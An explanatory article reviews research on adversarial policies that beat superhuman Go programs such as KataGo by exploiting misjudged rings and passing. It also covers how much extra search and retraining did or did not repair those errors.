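In self-play, each side benefits from the other's weaknesses, so training should remove any weakness that the program can find in itself. Fictitious play, a method from 1951, is an idealised version of self-play in which each player repeatedly chooses the best response to the average of the opponent's earlier strategies. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, these averages provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. A player who follows an equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of 0.

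AlphaZero trains against its latest network rather than an average of all earlier ones. In rock-paper-scissors, training against only the latest opponent cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each new version beats the last but is no harder to exploit. Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that games like Go become more transitive as players improve, which suggested that such cycles would matter little at KataGo's level.

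The proof also assumes exact best responses, which account for every position the opponent could bring about. Self-play covers only the positions that arise in the program's own games. Timbers and colleagues point out that another player's legal moves can lead the program into unfamiliar positions, whether the player intends this or just plays badly.

### Two related attacks

Timbers and colleagues attacked AlphaZero with a method that applies to many games. When one player's policy is fixed, the game becomes a single-player task for the other, so they could use ordinary reinforcement learning to look for a best response. They trained the attacker with AlphaZero's loss function and a tree search that used the opponent's actual policy on the opponent's turns. They first tested the method against players that moved at random, and it earned at least 90% of the best possible result in every game.

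Wang and colleagues report that this attack won 90% of its Go games against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 visits per move. They estimate that AlphaZero with 800 visits played at a level between that of a top-300 human and slightly superhuman, so it remained uncertain whether a clearly superhuman program had similar weaknesses.

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, changed positions instead of training an opponent. They added one or two meaningless stones to positions from real games, where "meaningless" means that the stones affect the winning chances no more than a pass does. They checked this with a stronger program using 800 visits. Because that program could make the same mistake as the target, they also made it examine the move that had been best before the stones were added.

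In one example, Black could capture a large group of white stones. After the researchers added two stones elsewhere, KataGo with 50 visits saved four of its own stones instead. The policy network gave the capturing move such a low probability that the search never estimated its value correctly. With two added stones, the researchers could make KataGo with 50 visits play a losing move in 58% of the AlphaGo Zero self-play games they tested. Amateur players confirmed that KataGo's move was obviously inferior in 90% of the examples they checked.

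Wang and colleagues object that these positions are unrealistic. KataGo's network also receives the recent moves as input, and in the altered positions these imply that KataGo has just played a pointless move. An attacker who could force KataGo to play a particular move would also have easier ways to win, such as making it resign. The experiment therefore shows that the network makes serious errors in positions close to ordinary ones, but not that an opponent could reach the altered positions in a game.

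### Training against a fixed victim

Wang and colleagues allowed their adversary only legal moves. During training and play, it could submit any position to KataGo's network and read the output, but it had no access to the network's weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this much access. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected the strongest publicly available Go program to be unusually hard to exploit.

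The adversary learned much as AlphaZero does, but by playing against KataGo instead of itself. It trained only on positions where it was the adversary's turn, because the aim was to exploit KataGo's moves, not imitate them. Its network had 6 blocks of layers, compared with KataGo's 40, and needed about a fiftieth of the computation to evaluate a position.

The adversary's network started with random weights. An untrained network that loses every game to KataGo learns almost nothing from wins and losses alone, because every result is the same. KataGo's extra training targets, such as the final score and the owner of each point, helped because they vary even among lost games.

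The researchers also used a curriculum, a series of increasingly strong opponents. KataGo's developers have published networks from throughout its training, so the adversary could start against an early, weak one. It moved on to the next when it won more than half its games. The second adversary played eleven networks that used no search, then faced the strongest one searching with 2 visits per move, then 4, and eventually 131,072. Once the victim used search, the adversary had to win 75% of its games before the number of visits increased.

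### How the adversary's search models the victim

AlphaZero's search simulates the opponent's replies with its own network, so an adversary using it would miss the victim's mistakes. Wang and colleagues therefore changed the search so that on the victim's turns it samples a move from the victim's policy network. On the adversary's turns, the search uses the usual selection rule.

Suppose the adversary considers setting a trap. The victim has one reply that wins and another that loses, and its policy network gives them probabilities of 2% and 98%. An ordinary search with accurate values would concentrate on the winning reply, so the trap's value would approach −1 for the adversary. The modified search samples the victim's likely replies, so the value approaches

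0.98 · (+1) + 0.02 · (−1) = 0.96

The trap would lose against perfect play but is an excellent choice against this victim.

The modified search averages the network's estimates only for positions where the adversary is to move, along with the results of finished games. Positions where the victim is to move have a weight of zero. This matches the training data, which contains no such positions.

The modified search models the victim as playing without search, so it underestimates the strength of a victim that searches. The researchers also built a version that runs the victim's full search at every simulated victim turn. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for the victim, this version would need around 2.5 million evaluations per move. They used the first version, which needs less computation, for their main results.

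### The pass attack

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) against KataGo's strongest network playing without search. The adversary searched with 600 visits per move. Training it took about 20 days of computation on one V100 graphics processor, at most 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo's network.

The adversary secures one corner, lets KataGo spread over the rest of the board and leaves a few stones in KataGo's area. KataGo then passes without capturing them. The adversary passes too, which ends the game.

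Suppose the adversary's corner is worth 50 points. On the rest of the board, KataGo has 40 stones and the adversary has 10 dead ones, and every empty area touches both colours. Under human scoring, the players would remove the dead stones and KataGo would win 311 to 50. Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, the dead stones stay on the board and the empty points around them belong to nobody, so the adversary wins 60 to 40, enough to overcome the komi of 6.5.

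Wang and colleagues examined 250 of these games. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them, and won the 3 in which it did not pass. After its last move, its value network always gave it more than a 99.5% chance of winning. The researchers suspect that the network misjudged these positions because they were too different from those in its self-play games. The adversary's own network predicted the results almost perfectly, so neural networks can learn to judge such positions correctly.

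The researchers also tried simple programmed strategies. The best one played random moves near the edge of the board and won 45% of its games as White against the same network, usually because of the komi. The trained adversary won with either colour, often by more than 50 points. An older KataGo network without search lost every game to an opponent that played random legal moves and passed when that would win.

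### The objection about scoring rules

Lan and colleagues argue that the pass attack depends on an unusual scoring method, and that KataGo won these games by realistic standards. Some people also suspected that KataGo passed because its developers had adapted it to human customs, under which a player who is far ahead may reasonably pass.

KataGo has settings for human customs, but Wang and colleagues switched them off and used KataGo's modified Tromp-Taylor rules. No other rule set was more common in KataGo's training. Wu estimated that these rules made up between a few per cent and 20% of the training data, depending on which small variations count as the same rules.

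KataGo lost under the rules it had trained with and was using. Its value network's task was to predict the result under those rules, and it predicted a win just before KataGo lost. A human referee would have awarded these games to KataGo, which limits what the attack shows about Go as people play it.

### A ban on early passes

Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo's code so that it could pass only when it had no legal moves left outside its own provably safe territory. The first adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against this defended version. This restriction made little difference to KataGo's ordinary strength. The defended version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original when neither used search, and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits.

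The ban also created a new weakness. In a position called a seki, opposing groups share their last liberties, and whoever plays there first loses stones, so neither player should. In one such position, the original KataGo passed and won by 8.5 points, but the defended version had to play in the seki and lost by 25.5. Another adversary learned to set up these positions, but it could not beat the original KataGo.

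### The cyclic attack

The researchers repeated the training against the defended version. The new adversary learned to attack a cyclic group, a connected set of stones that forms a ring around other stones. They also tested it against the original KataGo to check that it was not just exploiting the ban on passing. The adversary used 600 visits per move in all these games.

| Victim | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
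|---|---|---|
| Defended KataGo | No search | 1,048 of 1,048 (100%) |
| Original KataGo | No search | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) |
| Defended KataGo | 4,096 | 1,007 of 1,052 (95.7%) |
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 (97.3%) |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The adversary beat it while searching only about a seventh as much. The adversary's win rate fell as KataGo searched more, but it still won most of its games when KataGo used far more than 4,096 visits.

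The objection about scoring doesn't apply to these games, because the adversary actually captures the group. Wang and colleagues confirmed that it won none of them by the passing trick. Its wins are usually large. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists eight sample wins against the defended version with 4,096 visits, by 47.5 to 133.5 points. In two sample losses the margins are larger, at 155.5 and 231.5 points, because the adversary gives up most of the board to set the trap.

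Finding this attack took much more computation than finding the first. It used about 2,223 processor-days, or 14% of KataGo's training computation, but only about a million games, fewer than 2% of the number KataGo had trained on. Most of the computation went to running the victim's large searches late in the curriculum. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's training computation, already won 94% of its games against the defended version of KataGo with 4,096 visits.

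Before the adversary learned to attack rings, it used a different method. After about 220 million training steps, this method consistently beat the strongest KataGo network playing without search. The adversary lured KataGo into building a large group with few liberties and surrounded the group with single stones that KataGo could capture. KataGo often filled one of the group's last two liberties to keep its stones connected, and the adversary then captured them all. The method almost never worked when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits.

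From about 270 million training steps onward, the adversary mostly attacked rings of stones, but until nearly 500 million steps it struggled against victims that used search. By then it had learned to set traps that took more moves to complete, which made them harder for search to detect.

During this training, the adversary became worse at beating one of the early, weak KataGo networks. A Go expert on the team studied a sample of the games and thought that this network did not understand the trap any better. When far ahead, the network played many unnecessary defensive moves, some of which happened to save the group.

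### One game from lure to capture

The same expert analysed a game in detail. KataGo, with 1,600 visits per move and the ban on passing, played Black against the adversary.

The adversary's opening moves were poor, and before move 10 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 90%. A strong human player would also have had a large advantage as Black. At move 20, the adversary began to build a small, dead-by-normal-standards group in one quarter of the board as bait. Elsewhere, it played mostly on the second and third lines from the edge and left the centre to KataGo. The expert suspected that KataGo's strength in the centre later led it to ignore threatening moves.

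At move 74, the adversary started using its dead stones to help surround KataGo. Over more than 100 moves, it led KataGo to form a group in the top left that closed into a loop, while surrounding that group from outside.

Until White's move 189 made escape impossible, KataGo could have saved the ring, and would then have won by a huge margin. Someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found the saving moves, but KataGo played elsewhere. KataGo had no chance of recovering from the loss, though the game continued for another 109 moves.

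The expert also examined ten games that the adversary lost. In all ten, the adversary had built a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In four, it could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn but let KataGo save it. Some of these mistakes happened because the adversary's search modeled KataGo as playing without search, and without search KataGo would not have defended in time. In the other six, KataGo broke through the surrounding stones or connected the ring to another group. These moves would also have been natural ways to finish a game it was winning, so they are not evidence that it had detected the danger.

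### Why the network misjudges the ring

Wu suggested an explanation based on how the network processes the board. Its layers pass information between neighbouring points, and this information can travel around a ring back to where it started. If the network cannot detect that it has already counted a liberty, it may count the same one several times and greatly overestimate the group's safety. Wang and colleagues present this as a hypothesis.

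They found more direct evidence that the ring matters by comparing pairs of nearly identical positions. In one pair, they broke the ring by changing the colour of a single stone. This didn't affect the liberties, the safety of any group or the best next moves, and it changed the score by at most one point. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

Rings of this kind are rare in normal games, so self-play gives the network few chances to learn about them. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs built on AlphaZero's design, share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low partly because the adversary's search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of those of its new opponents. A Go expert who learned the method from the adversary's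 games also beat Leela Zero.

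## What more search did against the attacks

An adversary's win over a program that searches shows only that the search failed to correct some error in time. If search amplified the victim's value errors, a fixed adversary would win more often as the victim's visits increased. It would also be possible to find single positions where the victim reliably chose the right move with few visits and a losing move with many. Wang and colleagues varied how much the victim searched, both in games and in single positions.

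### How wrong the victim's estimates were

In the pass-attack games, KataGo's final estimates put its chance of winning above 99.5%, but it won only 1.2% of them. On the scale from −1 to +1, its estimates were at least 0.99 and the average result was about −0.98, so the error was nearly as large as possible. One move before losing, its predicted margin was a win by 134.5 points on average, but it lost by an average of 86.3.

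It makes little difference here which meaning of "true value" we use. Once KataGo has passed, the adversary can pass too and win, because two passes in a row end the game, so KataGo's position is lost against perfect play as well.

In the cyclic attack, KataGo's value network typically put KataGo's chance of winning above 99% for most of the game. In some games the estimate then swung wildly before it collapsed, often just one move before the adversary captured the ring. The adversary's own estimates changed more slowly and were less confident.

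For much of a cyclic game, KataGo's 99% estimate that it would win may have been right under perfect play. In the game the Go expert analysed, KataGo could still have saved its ring and won until move 189. But the estimate was badly wrong as a forecast of the result against this adversary, and after the last chance to save the ring, it was wrong under perfect play too. To avoid the loss, the search has to reveal that the ring needs defending while a defence still exists.

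### Win rates at different amounts of search

The adversary used 200 visits per move in the pass attacks below and 600 in the cyclic attacks. The victim was the original KataGo, without the ban on early passes.

| Attack | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pass attack, victim modelled without search | No search | 100% of 160 games |
| Pass attack, victim modelled without search | 8 | 15.3% |
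| Pass attack, victim's search simulated | 8 | 87.8% |
| Pass attack, victim's search simulated | 16 | 8% |
| Pass attack, either version | 32 or more | The attack fails |
| Cyclic attack | No search | 100% of 1,000 games |
| Cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 games |
| Cyclic attack | 1 million | 82% of 50 games |
| Cyclic attack | 10 million | 72% of 50 games |

A search of 16 visits was enough to defeat the pass attack, even when the adversary simulated KataGo's search accurately. At 8 visits, the adversary's win rate fell to 15.3%, but that drop exaggerates the improvement because the adversary predicted KataGo's replies as if KataGo did not search. When it simulated the actual 8-visit search, it won 87.8% of its games. Giving the adversary more visits of its own did not help it against KataGo at 8 visits. The simple programmed attacks, such as random moves near the edge, no longer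 worked well once KataGo used just four visits.

The cyclic attack still won most games against far more search. The two highest settings had only 50 games each, so an observed 82% is compatible with a true win rate of about 69% to 91%, and 72% with about 58% to 84%. Chance could easily explain the difference between these two results, but not the fall from 97.3% to 72%. (An appendix to *Adversarial policies in Go* gives 76.7% instead of 72% for the match against ten million visits, which is well within the same range.) When the attack won at this level, it still won by large margins. The paper shows six sample wins against ten million visits, by 89.5 to 167.5 points.

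Ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. To finish the games in a reasonable time, the researchers used 1,024 parallel search threads for the games with ten million visits and 10 for those with one million. Each thread chooses which moves to explore before the results of the other threads' current searches are available, so a search with many threads tends to be weaker than a single-threaded search with the same number of visits. A single-threaded KataGo with ten million visits might have lost somewhat less often.

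Search also helped much less against the attacks than in ordinary play. By the Elo formula, the adversary's 97.3% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 620 points, and its 72% win rate to about 160. KataGo therefore gained about 460 points from roughly 2,400 times as many visits, or about 40 points per doubling. For an older KataGo network in ordinary play, Wang and colleagues extrapolate a gain of about 834 points from 1,600 to 80,000 visits, or nearly 150 per doubling. The comparison is rough, because the networks and the ranges of visits differ and the adversary's results violate the assumptions behind Elo ratings. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap for retrained victims, which needed more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat themselves.

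### Other reasons why the win rate could fall

A fall in the adversary's win rate does not prove that KataGo judged the rings better. Wang and colleagues point out that the adversary's search models a victim without search, so the model becomes less accurate as the real victim searches more. An older version of the cyclic adversary won all its games when it simulated the victim's search exactly, but not all of them when it used the model without search.

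The adversary lost nine of its 50 games against KataGo at one million visits. In five of those losses, it had already trapped a ring and had a winning position, but then made a mistake that let KataGo escape. The researchers returned to the five positions and let the adversary simulate KataGo's search with different numbers of visits.

| Simulated victim visits | Positions where the adversary found the right move |
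|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 0 of 5 |
| 10 | 2 of 5 |
| 100 | 3 of 5 |
| 1,000 | 3 of 5 |
| 10,000 | 4 of 5 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 5 |

In five of its nine wins, KataGo was in a lost position before the adversary made mistakes. If the adversary had won those five games, its win rate would have been 92% instead of 82%.

The adversary had also trained against victims with at most 131,072 visits, and a victim with a million may play differently from the ones it trained against.

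Finally, a KataGo with more search might build fewer rings without understanding them any better. Wang and colleagues compare this to a person who hates mushrooms, who is less likely to eat a poisonous one even if they are bad at identifying them. Building fewer rings cannot explain the five games above, in which KataGo used a million visits per move and still built the ring and let the adversary surround it.

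All these effects could lower the adversary's win rate even if search did not improve KataGo's judgement of rings, and they could also hide some amplification. A cleaner test gives the victim the same position each time and varies only the search.

### Decisive positions with more search

The Go expert on the team picked ten games that KataGo, using 1,600 visits per move, had lost to an older version of the cyclic adversary. In each, he found the last position from which KataGo could still have won with best play on both sides. He chose positions in which the moves were fairly clearly right or wrong. The researchers then had KataGo search each position with up to 500,000 visits and recorded its top-ranked move.

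| Visits | Winning move | Inconclusive move | Losing move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

An inconclusive move postpones the decision, typically by making a strong threat that the opponent must answer. Afterward the situation is essentially unchanged, and KataGo can still find the right move.

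In one position, KataGo's choice of move did not improve steadily with more search. It ranked a losing move highest at 1,600 and 5,000 visits, a winning move at 50,000, an inconclusive one at 100,000, and a winning one again at 250,000 and 500,000. This is the only case in the table where more search led to a worse choice. It is weak evidence of amplification, because the inconclusive move did not lose the game and KataGo returned to a winning move with more visits. The search also has some randomness, and the results do not show how often repeated searches at 100,000 visits would choose the same move. KataGo did not switch from a winning move to a losing one in any of the ten positions.

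The researchers ran the same test on six positions where the adversary needed only three moves from KataGo's decisive mistake to the capture. KataGo found the right move in two positions at 50,000 visits, four at 250,000 and five at 500,000. In the sixth, it failed at one million visits but succeeded at 2.5 million and ten million. More search did not worsen the result in any position.

No adversary takes part in these tests, so an adversary's faulty model of the victim can't explain the results. But the researchers chose positions that KataGo had already misplayed with 1,600 visits, so its score at that setting had to be zero and could only improve at others. Some of the improvement could come from rerunning a partly random search, though chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the score rose steadily over several settings. The selection still limits what the tests can show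 about amplification, because it excluded any position that KataGo plays correctly with 1,600 visits and wrongly with 500,000.

Even very large searches failed against a stronger version of the attack. The researchers took five positions from randomly chosen games that KataGo had lost to this version with one million visits per move. Each position was KataGo's last chance to win. They gave KataGo one billion visits in each, about a hundred times as many as in typical tournaments between programs, and it chose a losing move in all five.

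### Traps set further from the capture

The stronger adversary seems to have learned to set traps that are harder for search to find. Wang and colleagues compared 25 randomly chosen wins by the older adversary, against KataGo with less search, with 25 by the fully trained adversary, against KataGo with ten million visits. In each game, they counted the moves from KataGo's last chance to win until the fastest possible capture of the ring. The average was 6.36 moves in the first group and 8.36 in the second. If the true averages were equal, a difference this large would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time.

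The comparison includes only games that the adversary won, so selection could explain part of the difference. A victim with ten million visits escapes the easier traps, so its losses include only the harder ones. The researchers argue that this effect cannot be substantial, because the adversary still won 76.7% of its games.

Judging by the paper's own numbers, selection could explain much of the difference in trap length. Six of the 25 traps in the group with less search were three moves long, while none in the other group was shorter than five. Removing those six games, 24% of the group, raises its average from 6.36 to 7.42 moves, which is more than half of the difference. KataGo won about that share of its games against the fully trained adversary. The real effect of selection is probably smaller, since KataGo also won some games for other reasons, including the adversary's blunders.

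Games sampled during training also suggest that the adversary's traps became deeper, since it began to consistently beat victims with more search only when it set longer traps.

### Why depth matters

The two attacks differ in how many moves ahead the search must look to reach a correct value, either at the end of the game or in a position that the network evaluates accurately.

In the pass attack, the game ends in two moves if KataGo passes and the adversary passes in reply, and the rules then determine the result. Suppose the network values the position after KataGo's pass at 0.99. The first visit to the pass returns 0.99, and if the next visit follows the adversary's pass, it returns −1. The average drops to almost 0 while the other moves still look good, so the search shifts towards them. With only eight visits, the pass may still get the most visits because of its high prior probability.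 This would explain why the attack weakened at 8 visits and failed at 32.

In the cyclic attack, the end of the game is usually far beyond the reach of the search. However, the network usually rates its position as losing by the time the adversary captures the ring, and often one move earlier, so the search only has to get close to the capture. But the search predicts the adversary's moves with KataGo's own policy network, which may assign a low probability to attacking the ring if the network rates the ring as safe.

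The amount of search needed to follow a line to its end can grow quickly with the line's length. Suppose the search gives the one necessary move 2% of its visits at each step. Then one visit in 50³, or 125,000, reaches the end of a three-move line, and one in 50⁸, or about 39 trillion, reaches the end of an eight-move line. A real search is more efficient because it sends more visits down a line as soon as the values there begin to change. But if the estimates stay wrong until near the end of the line, five extra moves can outweigh a thousandfold increase in search.

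The number of moves in a trap only partly explains how hard it is to solve. KataGo did not solve the six three-move traps any sooner than the ten other positions. At 50,000 visits, it found the right move in two of the six and five of the ten. The samples are tiny, but the difficulty must also depend on the probability the policy network assigns to the necessary moves and on how many plausible alternatives there are. The researchers' expert judged the traps set for the ten-million-visit victim to be both longer and more complex.

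Other known weaknesses of Go programs also involve long sequences. For example, programs without KataGo's ladder input sometimes misjudge ladders even with thousands of visits per move.

Wang and colleagues also built a position by hand in which Black has several separate groups and can always win by connecting them. Whenever White plays between two groups, Black must connect those two immediately. A beginner can follow this rule, but Black loses the game by failing to respond even once. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the games. The researchers think this happened because Black has to play a long sequence without a mistake.

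### What the adversary's training and search contributed

The adversary found the errors that beat KataGo by training against it. Against the same KataGo network at a fixed 4,096 visits, its win rate rose from near zero to 64.6% once it had trained with 4.7% as much computation as KataGo had, and it kept rising after that. Training rewarded the adversary for reaching positions that KataGo misjudged. Its later training opponents used more search, so only traps that still worked against that search kept winning.

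This process exploits value errors through optimisation, but the optimisation happens in the adversary's training rather than in the victim's tree search. The adversary became more successful with more training and less successful when the victim searched more.

Against KataGo with 4,096 visits, the adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits of its own. More visits did not help and may have hurt, but about 150 games per setting are too few to be sure. This is the closest any whole-game result comes to showing that search made a program worse, and that program was the attacker. A likely cause is that the adversary's search models KataGo as playing without search, which would mislead a larger search more often. A decline for that reason would not be search amplification, because the error would be in the model of the opponent rather than in the value estimates.

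### Did search amplify the victim's errors?

The published results do not show that search amplifies KataGo's errors. In both attacks, the adversary's win rate fell as KataGo searched more, and KataGo did not switch from a winning move to a losing one in any of the 16 positions tested at several visit counts. The errors persisted because search corrected them too slowly, as theory predicts when a network repeats the same mistake throughout one part of the tree. Wang and colleagues conclude that search can make such programs more robust but will not make them fully robust on its own.

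This conclusion is firmer for whole games than for individual decisions, because KataGo could lose fewer games overall with more search and still play worse in some positions. The five positions that KataGo got wrong even with a billion visits would be useful for testing this, but the researchers report no tests there with fewer visits or with the policy network alone. If KataGo found the saving moves with 100 visits and repeatedly missed them with a million, that would be evidence that search amplified the error. If it missed them at every setting, search would only have failed to correct the error. A fair test would also need positions that KataGo plays correctly with little search, since those are the only ones where more search could do harm.

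## Attempts to repair the value network

More search did not remove KataGo's errors about rings, so a lasting fix has to change the network. KataGo's developers added rings to the training positions. Tseng and colleagues trained the network against a series of adversaries and also rebuilt it without its usual layers. These attempts also test what causes the errors, because if the errors persist after a change, the part that changed was not their only cause.

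A repaired network may have learned to beat only the attack it trained on, so testing the repair properly means training a new adversary against the repaired network.

### Cyclic positions in KataGo's training

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began playing 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. They wrote the first positions by hand, based on the original adversary's games. Go players online then found other kinds of ring, and the developers added positions with those rings until games started from cyclic positions made up a few tenths of a per cent of the total.

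If the network evaluated rings incorrectly only because they were rare in its training data, this training should have helped, and it did help against the original adversary. By May 2023, that adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo with 32 visits, and 119 of 2,050 (5.8%) against the network without search.

Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 processor-days against the repaired networks. Its win rate recovered to 47% over 400 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, and it won 7 of 40 games against KataGo with 100,000 visits. It still won by capturing rings, though in a slightly different way. So the network had learned to handle the rings in its training positions but had not learned to judge rings in general.

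The new attack needed more computation than the original for each percentage point of win rate, so Wang and colleagues thought that much more training of this kind might make KataGo impractical to exploit. Tseng and colleagues attacked two later networks, from December 2023 and May 2024, which had received about 3.3 and 4.7 times as much of this training.

### The gift attack

To encourage new strategies, Tseng and colleagues started one adversary from an early version that had not yet learned to attack rings, then trained it against the December 2023 network. The adversary won 91% of its games when KataGo used 512 visits, although they estimate that this network is already superhuman with 64 visits.

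The attack depends on the rule against repeating an earlier board position. KataGo plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two stones, a move that relies on KataGo capturing one back. But the adversary has arranged the board so that this recapture would repeat an earlier position, which is illegal. One of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life, and KataGo loses the game.

KataGo had trained under this rule, and one of the network's inputs marks the moves that the rule forbids. The gift of two stones would not have helped KataGo even without the rule. Missing information therefore can't explain the mistake. David Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudge these positions, so the weakness is probably not a side effect of the training on rings. These positions also show that KataGo has serious weaknesses that don't involve rings.

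Search corrects this error fairly quickly. The attack's win rate dropped sharply once KataGo used more than 1,024 visits. Only a few moves separate the gift from the damage it causes, and the adversary cannot lengthen this sequence as it can in a cyclic attack. The attack also works only if KataGo searches the area enough to rate the gift highly but not enough to reach what follows, which becomes harder to arrange as the search grows.

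### New rings against the repaired networks

The December 2023 network was still vulnerable to cyclic attacks. After further training, an adversary won 65% of its games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. The adversary nearly always built the same shape inside the ring, so Tseng and colleagues suspected that KataGo's training had left fewer weaknesses to exploit.

In February 2024, the developers added positions from this attack and the gift attack to KataGo's training. The repair again worked against the attacks it targeted. Against the May 2024 network, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits.

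Another adversary then needed only 293 additional processor-days of training to beat the May 2024 network. It won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536 by building a larger, elongated ring. The researchers stopped its training while its win rate was still rising.

This adversary also won 35% of its games against the older December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, more than the adversary trained against that network did. The weakness to large rings therefore predated the February repair, and the previous adversary had not found it. At 4,096 visits, the new cyclic attacks on the networks of May 2023, December 2023 and May 2024 won 47%, 65% and 75% of their games. The adversaries were trained differently, so these figures do not prove that KataGo became easier to attack, but they show no progress against new cyclic attacks.

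### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues also automated the process. They started from the 2022 network that Wang and colleagues had attacked, and alternated between retraining KataGo against the latest adversary (defence) and training that adversary further against the new KataGo (attack). During defence, KataGo played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the adversary and the rest against itself to preserve its ordinary skill.

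KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against each adversary at 256 visits. It also kept beating the earlier adversaries, because its training data still contained the games against them. Training therefore did not cycle through the same strategies, as it can in rock-paper-scissors. But KataGo rarely reached 100%, even though each adversary played Go very badly apart from its one trick.

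After the ninth defence, the researchers trained a final adversary against KataGo playing with at most 512 visits. The adversary won 59% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 42% when it used 65,536. The original 2022 KataGo won 66% of its games against the retrained network when both used 4,096 visits, so the retraining had also somewhat weakened the network's ordinary play.

All nine adversaries attacked rings, and they varied mainly in the size and location of the ring and in the adversary's own stones inside it. One built a very large inner group, others built small ones, and the last built a compact diamond of stones. These differences hardly matter to a human player, who can answer all the attacks by capturing the inner group before the ring falls, but KataGo had to learn each version separately.

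### Adversaries that had not taken part in the rounds

The final adversary had developed alongside the networks it attacked. For a more independent test, Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary against the network produced by the nine rounds. They started from the early version that did not yet attack rings, but it still learned to attack them.

This adversary gets KataGo to build a ring that contains bamboo joints, which are two pairs of stones with a one-point gap between the pairs. A bamboo joint is normally a secure connection, because if the opponent plays on one of the two points in the gap, the owner can play on the other. The adversary surrounds the ring and threatens to cut a joint. KataGo makes the usual connecting move, which fills a liberty that the ring needs, and the adversary captures the whole ring. KataGo could have saved it by capturing one of the adversary's many exposed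 stones.

The fresh adversary won 81% of its games when KataGo used 512 visits, but only 4% when it used 4,096. Another adversary, which started from the finished cyclic attack of 2022, won 91% and 5% respectively. Search corrected the errors that these two adversaries exploited far better than those that the ninth-round adversary exploited. By the Elo formula, between 512 and 4,096 visits, KataGo gained about 270 points against the fresh adversary each time its visits doubled. Against the ninth-round adversary, it gained only about 30 points per doubling between 4,096 and 65,536 visits.

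Retraining plus a moderate search is not a sufficient defence, despite the low win rates at 4,096 visits, because the ninth-round adversary beats the same network even when that network uses far more search. The fresh adversary's progress had stalled by the end of its training, but this is also weak evidence that the defence works, since the original cyclic adversary stalled too before it suddenly began to beat deep search.

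### A network without convolutions

KataGo and the other Go programs with this weakness process the board with convolutional layers, which combine each point with its neighbours. Wu suggested that such a network learns a local rule for deciding whether a group is alive, and that this rule fails for large groups. Each layer of a transformer can directly combine information from distant parts of the board. If convolutions cause the error, a transformer should judge rings correctly.

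Tseng and colleagues replaced the main part of KataGo's network with a vision transformer, a type of network designed for images, and kept KataGo's input features and output layers. The transformer divides the board into patches of 2 by 2 points. They trained the network only through self-play. Training took 563 processor-days, far less than KataGo's, but with 65,536 visits the network reached an estimated rating slightly above the highest that any human has held.

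The original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of its games against this program at 512 visits, although it had never trained against a transformer. After 409 more processor-days of training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The same adversary also beat a small convolutional network that the researchers trained with similar settings, so the attack does not depend on anything specific to transformers.

Both networks became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they became stronger at ordinary Go. The convolutional network developed the weakness at a lower playing strength, so the transformer may be slightly more robust.

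The transformer program wrongly evaluated a position on an 11 by 11 board in which Black is winning. Over ten trials with 512 visits, it gave White an average winning chance of 79.9%. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, that estimate fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, the program gave White a 6.5% chance in the original position, so in this case a search four times as large corrected nearly all of the error.

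These results rule out convolutions in the main part of the network as a necessary cause. They do not show that convolutions make no difference, or that every transformer would fail. Tseng and colleagues doubt that a few more layers would help, because 16 layers should be enough to follow a ring on a small board. They leave open whether a much deeper transformer would judge rings correctly.

### ResTNet, a hybrid network

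*ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined the two designs by placing transformer layers between convolutional ones. A later version of the work, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024), compared a ten-block hybrid with a ten-block purely convolutional network. Both networks learned from one million games between strong human players instead of from self-play.

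The researchers took 24 games that the cyclic adversary had played against KataGo, each with a ring on the board. They first tested how well both networks could predict who would own the stones at the end. They then had both networks play against the adversary from these positions, 30 times each.

| Test | Convolutional network | Hybrid network |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error in predicted ownership | 2.58 | 1.07 |
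| Games in which the attack succeeded | 70.4% | 23.9% |
| Wins against four small KataGo networks | 53.6% | 60.9% |

Ownership is +1 for Black and −1 for White, so a completely wrong prediction has a squared error of 4, while always predicting 0 gives an error of 1. The convolutional network often predicted the wrong owner with high confidence. The hybrid was much better, but on average its predictions were still no more accurate than always predicting 0.

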